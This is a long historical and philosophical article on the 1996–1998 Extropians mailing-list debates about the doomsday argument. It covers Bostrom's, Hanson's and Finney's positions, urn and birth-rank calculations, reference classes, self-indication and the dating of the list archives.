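# The doomsday argument debates on the Extropians mailing list, 1996–1998

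## The doomsday argument and the mailing list that debated it

The doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about how long humanity will last. It is based on a person's birth rank, meaning their place in the order of all human births, which was about sixty billion for someone alive in the 1990s. That rank is unremarkable if only 100 billion people will ever live, but very early if many trillions will. Supporters conclude that considering our rank should raise our estimate of the probability that humanity will end early. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised the argument around the start of the 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie became its main advocate.

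Between November 1996 and August 1998, subscribers to the Extropians email list debated three times whether the doomsday argument holds. The most important messages came from Hal Finney, Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson. Bostrom later wrote a book on the problem, which covers much of what the list disagreed about.

The list belonged to the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in 1992. They meant "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, and More put "boundless expansion" among the movement's principles. Members discussed freezing the dead for later revival, copying minds into computers, and the settling of the galaxy by posthumans (descendants of ours, biological or not, with abilities far beyond our own). In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) concedes that the quality of such email discussions varied, "putting it mildly", but thinks the best were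 well ahead of printed books and journals. He remembers Finney and Hanson as two of the more thoughtful regulars. Finney was a programmer who had worked on the encryption software PGP. Hanson wrote from Caltech in 1996 and from Berkeley, as a health policy scholar, in 1998. Bostrom was a research student in philosophy at the London School of Economics, and he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998.

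The more people a predicted future contains, the more strongly the doomsday argument counts against it. The argument therefore poses little challenge to someone who expects humanity to die out within a few centuries, but it challenged the Extropians, who expected a long and populous future. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who found a version of the argument independently, put the chance that we will colonise the galaxy at about one in a billion, because colonisation would mean at least a billion times more humans to come than have lived so far. Bostrom (1997), in *The Doomsday argument*, a message of 13 July, told list members that they faced "a potential refutation of the core of the transhumanist world-view". If anything, he rated the argument's importance more highly a year later, when he called it, in a reply of 12 August 1998, probably "the most important thing that has happened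 in philosophy for a long time".

### The calculation

Bostrom explained the reasoning with two urns. One holds ten balls and the other a million, each set numbered from 1 upwards, and you do not know which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the draw is 100,000 times more likely if the left urn is the small one. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, you multiply your starting odds by that factor, so even odds become 100,000 to 1. The probability that the left urn is the small one rises from 0.5 before the draw (the prior) to 0.99999 after it (the posterior).

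The doomsday argument replaces the urns with two hypotheses about humanity and the number on the ball with your birth rank. Suppose that either 100 billion or 10 trillion people will ever live, and that you give the smaller total a prior probability of 10% based on ordinary evidence about wars, plagues and asteroids. If you count as a random draw from all humans, your chance of having any particular rank up to 100 billion is one in 100 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 10 trillion on the second. Your actual rank is therefore a hundred times more likely on the smaller total. This raises the odds of the smaller total from 1:9 to 100:9, which is a posterior probability of 100/109, or about 92%.

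The result depends heavily on the prior. If you had started at 0.1% instead of 10%, the same hundredfold shift would have left you at about 9%. In a July 1997 reply, Bostrom accepted that a tiny prior can withstand a large shift, but he doubted that even very good priors would keep doom from being almost certain.

The doomsday argument requires a single race of unknown size, and its two hypotheses are alternative estimates of that size. One subscriber misread them as two populations that both exist. Bostrom replied on 14 July 1997 that the argument would not work if one brief and one long-lasting race both existed. Each race would have its own sixty-billionth member, so knowing your rank would not tell you which race you belonged to.

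The argument also needs a population of which you are a random member, which philosophers call the reference class. Bostrom later gave the name "self-sampling assumption" to the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class. You cannot choose just any class. In *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, dated 1996 but actually from 1997, Bostrom points out that you cannot be a random sample of "oaks-or-humans", since you could not have turned out to be an oak. Nor can you use the class of everyone born on or after the day you were born, because you would rank very low in it only as a result of drawing its boundary at yourself. These limits still leave many possible classes, and the argument's prediction depends heavily on whether the class includes posthumans.

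*Investigations* also gives a name to the most important way of blocking the conclusion. Self-indication is the principle that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Bostrom called it an axiom at the time and an assumption later. In its simplest form, you weight each hypothesis by its number of observers before considering your rank. In the example, the larger total has a hundred times as many people, so the odds of 1 to 9 for the smaller total fall to 1 to 900. Considering your rank then multiplies the odds by a hundred, which returns them to 1 to 9.

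| Stage | 100 billion people | 10 trillion people |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 90% |
| Birth rank only | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Self-indication only | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Self-indication, then birth rank | 10% | 90% |

The match is exact whatever numbers are chosen. Bostrom credits the observation to a 1992 paper by Dennis Dieks and the demonstration to Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*. They start with the probability that a human history contains N people in all. Self-indication multiplies it by N. The chance of occupying any one position in such a history is 1/N. The two factors cancel for every N at least as large as your rank, so your rank only rules out totals smaller than itself.

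Kopf and colleagues compare this with two roads, one short and one long. A house picked at random from all the houses is probably on the long road. If you then learn that the house is, say, the seventh from the north end, the chances go back to even, because each road has exactly one seventh house.

They argued that whether the doomsday argument works depends on what the prior is a probability of, and they did not think they had refuted it. If the 10% is your probability that a history of 100 billion people occurs at all, self-indication applies and the probability stays at 10%. If it is your probability that you are living in such a history, it already takes your existence into account, and the probability rises to 92%. They found the first reading more natural. Hanson came to agree with them, while Bostrom thought the case against self-indication was stronger.

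### Carter, Leslie and Gott

Carter lectured on the argument but never published it as such. Leslie put it into print in 1989, having worked "only from rumours" about Carter's version, a phrase quoted in *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* Gott's paper followed in *Nature* in 1993. In a July 1997 message, Bostrom described all three men as developers of one idea. He had separated them by the time of his book *Anthropic Bias*, and its chapter *The Doomsday Argument* calls Gott's version simply incorrect (Bostrom, 2002).

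Gott assumes that we are at a random point in the sequence of all human births, so there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95%. Someone 2.5% of the way through has 39 times as many births ahead as behind, and someone 97.5% of the way through has one thirty-ninth as many. With sixty billion births so far, this gives a range of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion still to come. Bostrom's main complaint is that the calculation includes no estimate of the actual dangers. In his example, a terrorist on the way to Stonehenge with a truckload of explosives would be foolish to forecast the monument's future from its age. Kopf and colleagues report that Gott later said he had assumed a deliberately vague prior, proportional to 1/N.

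The Carter–Leslie version starts with an estimate of the dangers and shifts it. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) says he had put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, but raised it to 40% after weighing the dangers in light of the argument. That multiplies the odds by about thirteen, far less than the hundredfold shift in the example above. Leslie also believed that the argument is much weaker if the future is not yet determined, which may account for some of the difference.

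### The three debates

The argument first came up on the list in something closer to Gott's form. Hanson's essay "The Great Filter", on our prospects of expanding into the universe, had mentioned Gott and Leslie in passing. On 14 November 1996 Finney (1996), in *Midpoint of history?*, quoted the remark and asked whether the argument made sense to people. He apologised for not having read the originals. As he understood the argument, about as many people should live after us as have lived before us, and he thought this weak. He also suggested that, if the argument's reasoning held, posthumans might be simulating our era over and over.

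Bostrom replied on 21 November 1996 that no such midpoint follows from the doomsday argument, and mentioned that he was trying to write a critique of the argument. Hanson, who joined on 3 December, complained that neither Gott nor Leslie had produced a precise Bayesian model to support their conclusions. Kopf and colleagues had published such a model two years before, and Hanson was citing it by August 1998. The first debate ended on 5 December with Finney. He had a copy of Leslie's book, *The End of the World*, by then and was looking for an Extropian future compatible with the argument.

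Bostrom opened the second debate with the urn example on 13 July 1997, saying that the list had reached no definite conclusion the first time. Patrick Wilken objected within five hours, comparing the reasoning to betting on a coin after ten heads in a row, and the exchange continued over the following days.

The third began after Doug Bailey recommended Leslie's book to the list. On 12 August 1998 a subscriber writing as mark@unicorn.com asked whether this was the argument discussed before, according to which half of all humans must already have been born. The subscriber evidently remembered Finney's summary better than Bostrom's correction. By the next day Bailey had started a thread for his own objection, which drew the others into the debate. Restating it on 15 August, he said that any member of any species who applied the argument would always conclude that extinction was near. Hanson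 spent 24 hours rereading Leslie's book and the papers and came out against the argument. He turned his case into an essay, *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* (1998), dated 27 August. On 30 August he summed up his position in *Doomsday Closing Argument* (1998), writing that he needed to stop.

### The archives and a misdated paper

One web archive, which the program hypermail generated in November 2002, holds messages from all three debates. Wei Dai, a subscriber, has a second copy that includes August 1998. The two archives give times in different zones, so Hanson's long message of 14 August 1998 is marked 16:08:29 in Dai's copy, which uses Pacific time, and 17:08:29 in the hypermail archive, which uses Mountain time. Time zones also affect the date of Hanson's closing message, which he sent late on the evening of 30 August, Mountain time, and which reached London on the 31st.

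Other defects are harder to repair. Bostrom's replies to Bailey and to mark@unicorn.com on 12 August 1998 have the same timestamp to the second, so it is impossible to tell from the timestamps which he wrote first. Some timestamps are plainly false. The index for August 2000, *Extropians By Subject*, covers dates from July 1996 to February 2036. Several headers lack the sender's name, including the header of Bostrom's message of 21 November 1996, though he signed that message at the end. His message of 15 July 1997 has neither a sender's name nor a signature, and is identifiable as his only because it answers a letter that Carl Feynman addressed to "Mr. Bostrom".

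That letter also helps to date *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*. The web version is marked 1996, but in November 1996 Bostrom was still trying to write his critique, and in July 1997 he announced to the list a paper he had "recently written". The opening of *Investigations* matches that announcement almost word for word. Feynman, who had just read the announced paper, asked about a reference class of people who know their approximate place in human history, and *Investigations* proposes that class. It also mentions being alive in 1997 and cites lectures Derek Parfit gave that March. Bostrom's own book dates his early paper to 1997. He may well have begun it in 1996, and he must have edited the web version afterwards, since it gives his address as Yale.

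The corrected date puts the paper after the list's first debate. In it Bostrom thanks Finney, Hanson and Dai, among others, for their comments.

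## Bostrom's defence of the argument, and the objections of Finney and others

The urn example persuades only people who already accept that they are like a ball drawn at random, and most of the objectors on the list did not accept this. Bostrom's better argument for that assumption starts with a thought experiment about amnesia.

### The amnesia argument

In *Investigations*, Bostrom developed a thought experiment from Leslie's book in which you are in an isolation chamber and have forgotten your birth rank. You think the total number of people who will ever live is equally likely to be 100 billion or 10 trillion. If you learn that your rank is above 100 billion, you can be certain of the larger total. Since that news would rule out the smaller total, learning that your rank is 100 billion or lower must count in its favour. Otherwise your probability for the smaller total could fall but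 never rise, and a bookmaker could sell you a set of bets on which you were bound to lose. Everyone would have a rank that low if the total were 100 billion, but only one person in a hundred would if it were 10 trillion. Learning that you have such a rank should therefore raise your probability for the smaller total from 50% to 99%.

Bostrom argued that it does not matter when you obtained a piece of evidence, only whether you have taken it fully into account. People who estimated humanity's prospects before they heard of the doomsday argument had not forgotten when they were living, but presumably had not noticed that it bore on the question. On 25 August 1998 he proposed a test in which you forget the hour of your birth, spread your belief over the possible hours, and then learn the hour again. If you do not end up with the beliefs you started with, you had overlooked something at the start.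 He claimed that when you do this with your birth rank, you end up expecting fewer people than you did before.

That follows only if you give the two totals the same odds inside the chamber as you gave them outside it. Hanson rejected this assumption because he thought an amnesiac should lean towards the larger total.

Bostrom called the chamber the best heuristic he knew of, but saw its limits. You can imagine forgetting your birthday and giving a probability of about 1/12 to having been born in March, but you cannot imagine forgetting everything except that you are a material object. Whatever remained would no longer be you, and its guesses would not reveal your probabilities. He inferred that you cannot regard yourself as a random sample of material objects. The next day he told Hanson, "You cannot forget that you exist!", so the chamber could not make you a random sample of all possible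 observers either.

Bostrom applied the same method to moments within a life. When the subscriber mark@unicorn.com asked why age should matter, Bostrom asked him to imagine waking every morning for a year with ten minutes of amnesia. If you had to bet on the day of the week, you would give each day a probability of 1/7 and "not Sunday" 6/7, because that stretch of the week is six times as long. Once you assign probabilities to stretches of time, Bostrom argued, you can treat your present moment as a sample from all the moments that observers ever live through, which he called observer-moments.

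### The two-world version

Hanson wanted a formal model, and Bostrom wrote one on 17 August 1998. The model replaces the billions of people with one agent who lives through one or two moments.

1. There are two possible worlds with equal prior probability. W1 has two consecutive states, S1 and S2. W2 has only S1, and then the world ends. The same agent lives in both.
2. Hanson is in S1 and knows it. He has to say how probable W1 is, and the tempting answer is 1/2.
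3. Now consider an agent like Hanson who does not know which state he is in. Suppose Hanson thinks this agent should give each world 1/2.
4. In W1 the agent is as likely to be in S1 as in S2, so his chance of being in S1 is 1/2. In W2 it is 1.
5. The agent learns that he is in S1. By Bayes' theorem his probability for W1 becomes (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1), which is 1/3.
6. The agent now has exactly the information Hanson has. If 1/3 is right for the agent, it is right for Hanson.

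Bostrom wrote only that the answer is below 1/2, but his numbers give 1/3. The third step is the disputable one. An agent who favoured W1 by two to one because it contains twice as many moments would end up at exactly 1/2 on learning that he was in S1. The model gives no reason to prefer equal odds, so it would not have persuaded someone who accepted self-indication.

### Which rule makes most people right?

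Bostrom gave a separate defence in a reply to Bailey on 13 August 1998. He granted that the argument would have misled cavemen, as any probabilistic argument misleads people in unusual positions. But he said that if everyone who ever lives applies it and guesses accordingly, a larger fraction of them will be right than if everyone rejects it.

The claim holds in the earlier example, with a 10% prior for a total of 100 billion people and 90% for 10 trillion. If people accept the argument, the first 100 billion guess the smaller total, and anyone born later knows that the larger one is correct. Everybody is right in the smaller history and 99% are right in the larger, so the average weighted by the priors is 99.1%. If people reject the argument, the first 100 billion guess the larger total, so everybody is wrong in the smaller history and right in the larger, and the average is 90%.

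Rejecting the argument does better if you count the number of people who are right instead of the fraction. The expected number is about 8.9 trillion if everyone accepts the argument and 9 trillion if everyone rejects it. Bostrom knew of this difficulty, because in *Investigations* he had considered a parallel case for self-indication, that adopting it would make more people right. He had dismissed it, saying that the number of other people who will be right seems "entirely irrelevant" to how likely extinction is. The fraction seems no more relevant. Bostrom suggested that the fraction might matter more for making the world better, since it determines what democracies decide, but that is a reason for wanting people to hold a belief and has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

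### "Every generation would have predicted doom"

This was the most common complaint. In July 1997 an unnamed subscriber imagined somebody with a birth rank of 100 running the same calculation 100,000 years ago and finding a total of a thousand people far more likely than sixty billion. In his first version of the complaint, in August 1998, Bailey noted that an urn holding ten balls today might receive another 9,999,990 tomorrow, and asked how a draw from today's urn could tell us anything about the final number. Bostrom replied that the relevant urn already contains every ball it will ever hold, because the sample is from everyone who will ever have lived. He thought not knowing one's position in time was equivalent to not knowing one's position in space.

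Bailey objected again two days later. He argued that something must be wrong if, by Bayes' theorem, only 99.999% of species should expect imminent doom, but in practice all of them would. (The 99.999% is the degree of confidence in the urn example and has nothing to do with how many species should draw the conclusion.) He asked Bostrom to describe anyone who could apply the argument without concluding that the end was near. Bostrom described two such people. One has strong empirical grounds for expecting her species to survive. The other believes that her species' population is constant, so she should expect the species to last about as long again as it already has. A forecast of near-term doom requires a population that has grown or will grow.

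Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, was bothered that the argument is wrong at most moments. He said that members of a species that lasts 100 million years could spend that whole time concluding that they were about to go extinct. Bostrom worked through the example, assuming a constant population and 97.5% confidence. A member living at time t concludes that the species will end before 40t, so only those alive in the first 2.5 million years wrongly predict an end before the 100-million-year mark. They make up 2.5% of all members, which is the error rate that 97.5% confidence should produce.

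Sullivan also asked whether the conclusion was that doom is imminent or only that we are somewhere in the middle. Finney and Bostrom both answered that "the middle" refers to a list of the species' members. If a species' population has exploded, the middle of that list can be very close in time to its end. Bostrom estimated that about 10% of all humans ever born were then alive.

Bostrom told Sullivan that, in response to the conclusion, we should redouble our efforts against every threat to the species, since doing so improves the priors. The Australian writer Damien Broderick had made the same point on Leslie's behalf in *Doomsday Argument* (1997). This answers the charge of fatalism, though how much these efforts could achieve depends on the size of the shift.

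### Coming first, and being chosen

Wilken objected that someone has to come first. By the argument's logic, Wilken said, a bystander at the launch pad could have told Neil Armstrong that he would probably die before reaching the moon, since many people have died and the first person to get there would be very unusual. Bostrom considered this ordinary induction, which Armstrong could override because he knew he was boarding a spacecraft. Strong independent evidence that humanity will last could override the doomsday argument in the same way, but Bostrom did not think we have any.

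Bostrom agreed that someone has to come first, which is consistent with the doomsday argument. *Investigations* addresses an objection similar to Wilken's, that any particular birth rank is improbable, so having one proves nothing. Bostrom replies there that the improbability of a rank alone never changes the probability of a hypothesis. An early rank does change it, because that rank is more probable on one hypothesis than on the other.

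Lee Daniel Crocker made the most careful of these objections in *Once more with the Doomsday Argument* (1998). He defined probability as the relative frequency with which a proposition is true within a fixed set of alternatives, and concluded that calculating one requires knowing how the sample was selected. If a fair coin chooses between an urn of 10 numbered balls and an urn of 100, and you then draw ball 7, the probability that you have the small urn is 10/11. If someone instead tips all 110 balls into a bag, attaches a beeper to one at random, and sorts them back into their urns, and the beeping ball is number 5, the probability that it is in the small urn is only 1/2, because the large urn was ten times as likely to receive the beeper. Crocker did not see how we could know that our own case resembles the coin toss rather than the random choice from the bag.

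The bag is a physical version of self-indication, and it gives the same cancellation. It is also the right model for the case where a short-lived and a long-lived race both exist, and Bostrom had told the list that the argument fails in that case. He held that our own situation was different because only one of the possible human races actually exists.

Crocker also argued that two hypotheses are too few. He proposed a row of urns holding 1, 2, 3 and so on up to N balls, with each ball standing for 100 billion people and each urn equally likely. Drawing ball 1 then gives the smallest urn a probability of 2/3 when N is 2 and about 1/2 when N is 4. When N is a billion, he said, the probability is much better than one in a billion but nowhere near 1. It is about 5%, nearly fifty million times the prior, so his example lowers the final probability of doom but does not block the shift towards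 it. Bostrom (1998) replied that the priors should come from empirical considerations. For a fuller answer, he referred Crocker to his paper defending the argument against Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, who had made a similar point. *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* sorts their remarks into five objections and rejects them all.

Bostrom told Crocker that in a sense you bet against yourself whenever you plan your life around how long the species will last. Crocker answered that this was why you are not an acceptable random sample. He argued that either other civilisations exist and we did not choose ours fairly, or ours is the only one and we may not bring in others. Bostrom's distinction between actual and possible races answers part of this, since rival hypotheses about a single race do not require a second one. The distinction does not show that we are a random sample of that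 race. Bostrom relied on the amnesia argument for that claim.

Bostrom accepted that real outsiders would weaken the doomsday argument. *Investigations* gives the example of a universe with a thousand people. A coin toss then adds ten more people on heads or one on tails. Discovering that you are one of the additions makes heads about ten times as likely as tails, because the additions make up about 1% of everyone after heads and 0.1% after tails. If there were no other people, the discovery would not change the odds. The outsiders therefore shift the probability towards the larger group, which works against the doomsday shift.

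Bostrom called the absence of such people the no-outsider requirement. When Sullivan asked whether the argument applies to one's own lifespan, Bostrom thought on that basis that it did not, because many observer-moments lie outside any one life. Leslie rejected the requirement, and so had more trouble with what the French mathematician Jean-Paul Delahaye called the Baby paradox, in which newborns predict that they will soon die. Intelligent aliens would also count as outsiders, but Bostrom did not find this very reassuring. He argued that the fact that we are not posthumans suggests that few aliens become posthumans either. If so, and if there are many alien species, nearly all of them must die out before that stage, and he asked why we should expect to do better.

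### Finney's objections

Finney raised the selection problem first, writing on 14 November 1996 that no selection procedure had picked him out of history, and that his country, schooling and interests made him far from typical even of his own time. He argued that he would live out his life in the same years whether or not humanity destroyed itself soon afterwards, so his being alive was equally consistent with both outcomes. Hanson, who had no sympathy for Gott's or Leslie's conclusions, still thought that seeing a certain population history up to your own time must tell you something, though he was not sure what.

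In August 1998 Finney told Bostrom that he disliked versions of the argument in which he might have been born at another time. Bostrom asked whether Finney knew the second of his birth. If he could be uncertain of the second, Bostrom asked, why not the year, as old people are in places without birth records, or the decade? Finney replied that there are limits, although perhaps not sharp ones. "I am a product of my times in a very fundamental way," he wrote. If he forgot only his date of birth, his other memories would still place it within five or ten years. The doomsday argument needs far more uncertainty than that, because it has to treat him as someone who might have been born at any time in history.

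Bostrom accepted that Finney, if his memories are accurate, was not born before 1900, but thought it much more doubtful that Finney could not exist without those memories. He added that Finney's view seemed to create problems for anyone who hopes to become posthuman, presumably because a person whose identity depends on their century might not survive such a change. This is a good reply to an Extropian, but it leaves open how much a person can forget. Six days later, when Hanson doubted that he could forget enough to wonder whether he was a Martian in 2200, Bostrom conceded that the amnesia heuristic "seems to gradually break down". He now claimed only that it sets a lower bound on what belongs in the reference class.

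In his second idea, Finney accepted the doomsday argument and looked for a future consistent with it. He borrowed a scenario from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler, in which humanity lives forever and spends much of its time simulating the past. The average person would then belong to whichever era posthumans simulate most. Finney guessed that this would be the transition from cavemen to "posthuman gods", with special attention to the people who saw it coming, such as Extropians discussing these ideas. Michael Lorrey replied within hours that people living in luxury would want novelty, and would mostly simulate primitive times for the hardship. Hanson objected that Finney was assuming a final "god level", and that no single transition need stand out if our descendants just keep growing.

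Bostrom dismissed the idea a week after Finney proposed it. He thought it naive to suppose that posthumans would watch our soap opera over and over, down to the trimming of fingernails. His better objection was that even if they enjoyed it, it would be efficient for many of them to watch the same simulation, so the audience would still outnumber the simulated people. We would again have to explain why we are not in the majority. This objection depends on how many viewers share a simulation, which Bostrom did not estimate. He later published his own simulation argument.

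Finney next suggested, on 5 December 1996, that almost everyone in the future might be a "mental descendant" of someone alive around 2000, for instance because minds running on computers had duplicated themselves. If they all remembered our time, then nearly everyone in history would have lived through it, and it would not be surprising that we do too. He was not certain that this worked. A defender of the doomsday argument might reply that we should still be surprised to find ourselves conscious now rather than later, when our copies are more numerous. Finney thought this reply assumed a questionable model of time.

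When mark@unicorn.com proposed much the same thing in 1998, Bostrom gave the reply Finney had anticipated, that you would be more likely to find yourself at a later stage of such a life than at an early one. Mark objected that nobody can reach a later stage without passing through the earlier ones and remembering them. That is true, but a person who lives through a whole week also passes through Sunday, and the chance that any given waking falls on Sunday is still only one in seven. Finney's copies are therefore of little use to anyone who accepts the weekday example, though someone who counts whole lives instead of stages can still use them.

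By August 1998 Finney had several times convinced himself that he had refuted the argument, but each time he found the matter harder than it looked. He now agreed that most members of most species who applied the argument would be right. His last proposal was that we are an exception, because we belong to the generation in which the argument first became known. He reasoned that every species that discovers the argument must have such a generation, whether it dies out soon afterwards or lasts for ages, so we cannot infer from belonging to ours how long our species has left. He compared the argument's discovery to that of fire, which need not come halfway through a species' history.

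Bostrom took Finney's reference class to be all observers who know about the doomsday argument. With that class, the argument predicts that few people will know of it in future, either because there will be few people or because they will have forgotten it. Finney had actually used a narrower class, comparing himself only with the generation that discovered the argument. That generation exists whether human history is short or long, so the class produces no shift in the probability of doom. However, Finney would then have to justify leaving out later people who know the argument just as well. Bostrom also modelled the idea another way, with some people having empirical priors that partly offset the shift.

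### How Bostrom's view changed

In November 1996 Bostrom did not think the reference class was a problem. Finney had asked how large a change would count as the end of the human race, and whether a transition to posthumans would qualify. Bostrom replied that Leslie had dealt with this, and that you can choose whichever class interests you, such as *Homo sapiens* or all intelligent life descended from humans, and consider your position in it. In August 1998 he recalled that he had once thought self-indication refuted the doomsday argument. That belief may have been the basis of the critique he was writing in 1996.

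By July 1997 he had changed his mind on both points. *Investigations* concludes that the argument had withstood every attempt at refutation, and that free choice of a class is only part of the answer. Leslie and Carter had said that even an absurdly narrow class does no harm, because the prior probability of extinction in, say, the week of your birth is so tiny. Bostrom answered that the evidence about wars and plagues stays the same whichever class you choose, while the size of the shift varies with the class. The same priors therefore cannot compensate for every choice. He listed five candidate classes:

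- people who actually think about the doomsday argument
- people who could understand it
- people who know their approximate place in history
- beings with self-awareness
- conscious beings

He could not say which was right, and suspected that there might be no fact of the matter.

Bostrom was less pessimistic on 15 July than in his remark about very good priors the next day. Carl Feynman had observed that nobody knew their approximate place in history until the last century or so. If the reference class included only people who know it, Feynman suggested, the argument might imply a 90% chance that everyone will forget their history between 2010 and 3000. Bostrom called the observation interesting and agreed that there might be an interpretation other than doom soon. In September he was still asking the list for ideas on the reference class, and said he would be "all ears".

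A year later that other interpretation had become central to his view. In mid-August 1998 he suspected that transhumanists might escape the argument's conclusion if posthumans are so different from us that they fall outside our reference class. Our early rank would then be evidence that beings like us will not continue in great numbers, but the reason could be that they change into something else. He considered this "metamorphosis" a viable alternative to doom, though not an obvious one, and warned that it too was awkward for people who hoped to survive into the posthuman world.

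On 28 August Bostrom told Hanson that he did not think the argument showed that doom was likely to strike soon, "or maybe even ever", and called its name "misleading". He thought it constrained theories of the future, ruling out many possibilities while permitting other, very different ones, and he promised to post a summary of the lessons at some point. He still accepted the probability shift he had defended in 1997, but he could not say what it predicted because he no longer knew which beings it applied to. In his closing message of 31 August he called the question of which beings to include, with posthumans as his example, "perhaps the biggest remaining philosophical problem in anthropic reasoning".

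## Hanson's case against the argument, and where he and Bostrom parted

Hanson thought the argument went wrong before anyone had to choose a reference class. He did not see why you should reason as if you were a random sample of anything, and between 14 and 31 August 1998 he repeatedly asked Bostrom for a formal model that would show where that assumption came from.

### Change, bias and size

Hanson opened on 14 August with four objections. One was that a valid doomsday argument would imply change but not necessarily doom, the same idea as Bostrom's "metamorphosis". Earlier that day Hanson had discussed a case in which all minds are either biological, living for decades at most, or post-biological, living for thousands of years or more. If exponential growth continues, a biological mind that considers itself typical of its kind should expect biological minds to die out within a few decades,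 but it can't infer from this how their successors will fare.

Hanson also thought that people define "like us" to suit themselves. They pick the latest big jump in intelligence and include anything at least that clever, which excludes monkeys but includes posthumans. In his essay, Hanson compares them to people who call anyone with at least their own level of schooling "educated" and then take pride in how well the educated do. When Hanson proposed animals, primates or conscious minds as less biased classes, Bostrom applied his amnesia test and doubted that anyone could forget whether he was a human or a flatworm.

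Hanson next objected that the effect is small in formal models. He cited a calculation by Oliver and Korb in which every total population up to some limit is equally likely beforehand. Learning a low birth rank then reduced the expected total by less than a factor of ten. Bostrom replied that this held only in the cases they had tried. He said that if the limit is U, the reduction is roughly log U, which has no upper bound.

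Bostrom's formula omits a factor of one half and the birth rank, r. Before you consider your rank, the expected total is U/2. Once you do, each total N from r to U has a weight proportional to 1/N, and the expected total is (U − r)/ln(U/r). When U is much larger than r, the expected total therefore falls by a factor of about ln(U/r)/2. This factor exceeds ten only when U is nearly 500 million times r, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ people for a rank of sixty billion. Hanson correctly conceded that the factor has no ceiling, but noted that log U grows "very very slowly".

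However, the expected total is a poor measure of danger, because very large totals dominate it. Suppose the limit is 60 trillion people. Considering your rank reduces the expected total from 30 trillion to about 8.7 trillion, a factor of only 3.5, but the chance that the total is at most 600 billion rises from 1% to 33%.

The effect is even larger in an example from Hanson's essay, where he supposes that the population grows exponentially until it reaches 10ᵈ and then suddenly ends, with d equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. Today's population of about 10¹⁰ rules out values of d below 10, so the median forecast is that the population will grow another 100,000-fold. If you also treat yourself as a random member of everyone who ever lives, each further tenfold increase becomes ten times less likely, and the median forecast is that the population will only double. Because the shift is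 small in some models and enormous in others, Hanson needed his last objection, that self-indication removes it.

### Three universes and sixty states

Hanson wanted to settle this with the standard method for modelling inference. You list every possible state, give each a prior probability, specify which states each agent can rule out, and rescale the probabilities of the rest to add up to one. He told Bostrom on 17 August that invalid arguments are hard to formalise, and he suspected the doomsday argument was "at root incoherent". Bostrom's two-world version did not change his mind. Hanson replied that once the states, the information and the prior are specified, "there's no more place for argument", so the claim to be a random sample could only be an argument for a particular prior.

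Hanson posted his own model an hour later. *Doomsday Example* (Hanson 1998) divides space into four places and time into five periods, so each universe has twenty slots. Each slot holds dead rock, a monkey, a human or a posthuman. In one of the three universes, humans never evolve. In another, they evolve and everything dies after time 4. In the third, posthumans replace them at time 5 and fill all four places.

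| Universe | Rock | Monkeys | Humans | Posthumans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No humans | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Doomed | 14 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Surviving | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

A state specifies which universe is real and which slot "I" occupy. That makes sixty states, and Hanson gave them equal priors. If you know that you are a human at time 4, four states remain, two in the doomed universe and two in the surviving one, so each universe has a probability of 50%.

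Bostrom's rule instead gives a 70% probability of doom if the reference class is humans and posthumans. It makes the doomed and surviving universes equally likely given that you exist, and then treats you as a random member of the class. The class has three members in the doomed universe and seven in the surviving one, and two of them in each universe are humans at time 4. Your chance of being a human at time 4 is therefore 2/3 in the doomed universe and 2/7 in the surviving one, which gives odds of 7 to 3 in favor of doom. The probability of doom would be 62.5% if the class also included monkeys, and 50% if it contained only humans.

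At first each man thought the other had made a mistake. Hanson argued that you are more likely to exist in the surviving universe, so the two universes could not have equal probabilities both before and after you learn that you exist. Bostrom denied the premise. He gave each of the three universes 1/3, ruled out the one without humans, and was left with 1/2 for each of the others. The calculation is consistent if you are certain to exist in either of them. In Hanson's model your chance of being a human or posthuman is 3/20 in the doomed universe and 7/20 in the surviving one, and the whole disagreement over the 70% comes from that difference. (Hanson did make one slip. The priors he attributed to Bostrom, 1/3, 7/20 and 3/20, add up to only 5/6. The last two should be 7/15 and 3/15.)

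Hanson's essay adds a fourth universe, in which a single human appears at time 3 and humanity then dies out. Hanson calculates the probability of this early doom for a human at time 3, using different reference classes. The probability is 60% if the class contains only humans, and 32% if it contains monkeys, humans and posthumans. He reports 72% for humans and posthumans, but his formula gives 68%. If you could have occupied any of the eighty slots, the probability is 1/3, the same as if you had not considered which slot was yours.

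### Does existing favour populous worlds?

Hanson's prior has self-indication built in, since a universe with more people contains more states in which "I" am a person. Bostrom raised two objections to this in *Investigations*.

Bostrom also objected that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers, self-indication raises that chance to certainty, without any need for observation. "Try sell that idea to the physicists!" he wrote. Hanson replied that the infinite universe needs a prior above zero, and that a probability of one is not quite certainty. Bostrom answered that the conclusion was still a strong one, and that it was hard to see how any empirical evidence could change it. He later developed this objection into the case of the "presumptuous philosopher".

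Hanson accepted the infinite universe on 16 August, but in his essay eleven days later he listed it among the problems with his approach. Bostrom did not think the conclusion as absurd as it sounds, because he had some sympathy for the philosopher David Lewis's view that all possible worlds are real. He also noticed that an infinite universe might undermine the doomsday argument even without self-indication. Every observer in it would be "infinitely early", so perhaps we could infer nothing from being early ourselves.

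The no-coincidence objection came from Derek Parfit. A coincidence requires two independent things. If you have amnesia and then learn that your birth rank is very low, you and the rank are independent. But you and your existence are not, because if you did not exist there would be nobody to pick you as the sample. Bostrom argued that your existence would be evidence of a large population only if someone wrote descriptions of all possible people on slips of paper, drew one at random, and found that the person described was real.

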